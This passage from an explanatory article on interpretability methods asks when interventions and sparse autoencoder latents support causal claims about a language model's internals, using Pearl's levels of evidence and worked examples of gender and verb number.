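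Testing on new inputs can therefore reveal that a map has memorised its training data, but it doesn't necessarily reveal a false link. To detect a false link, we need to test predictions about what the network does without the map. If topic controlled sentiment, the model should judge a wonderful breakfast negatively. If a coordinate were the carry, removing it should disrupt addition. We can also train the same kind of map on a link that can't exist, such as a carry of 3, and trust the real result only as far as it exceeds this control.

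Joshi and colleagues give a more general rule for what such evidence can support. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort claims into three levels: associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. For example, if changing an activation makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, then the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the activation is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist with new kinds of attack. By the same standard, the experiment with Pythia-1B shows that moving the state along a certain axis changes the verb, but not that the model uses gender to choose verbs.

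### Are latents safer?

An SAE learns its latents without any information about the researcher's high-level model, so its training doesn't reward connecting gender with verb number just to pass a test. This is an advantage over DAS. But an SAE latent can read along one direction and write along another, so an SAE isn't limited to rotations. In principle, a latent could read gender and write number, as the linear map in the worked example does.

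The reconstruction loss should prevent this when the two properties vary independently. If a latent for feminine subjects also added "plural", the reconstruction would be worse for every sentence about one woman. But when two properties nearly always occur together, like France and Europe or "short" and its first letter, a single latent can represent both with a lower loss. Sutter and colleagues speculate that an SAE could merge a discriminative and a steering direction in this way, and they compare the result to feature absorption, but they don't test it.

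Researchers can also reintroduce the target concept when they select latents. In many of the studies of facts about cities, they trained a mask on labelled interventions to select which latents to swap. The mask can't change the latents' directions, but if those directions overlap, it may not need to. Suppose 40 latents differ by 1 between a sentence about a man and one about a woman, and each writes 0.05 along the number direction. Swapping all 40 adds 2 to n, enough to change "is" to "are", even though none of them represents number. Without a mask, contributions of this size would partly cancel because some would be negative, but a mask can keep only those that help change the verb. This is an inference from the geometry, but it fits the finding that SAEs with random decoder directions score almost as well as trained ones when the mask can include any of their latents.

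The usual evidence for a latent's meaning doesn't show whether the latent reads and writes the same property. Joshi and colleagues place SAE training at the level of association, since a dictionary with low reconstruction error may not be the only one. Labels that predict when a latent is active belong to the same level. Steering adds evidence at the second level, intervention. But a latent that reads one property and writes another would pass both kinds of test, because its label would correctly describe what activates it and changing it would reliably affect the output. A more direct test could train a mask over SAE latents to make gender control verb number, then count how many latents the mask needs.

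Joshi and colleagues also describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under certain assumptions, these autoencoders are guaranteed to recover the concepts that vary, though not their order or scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them, and one latent may still combine the two.
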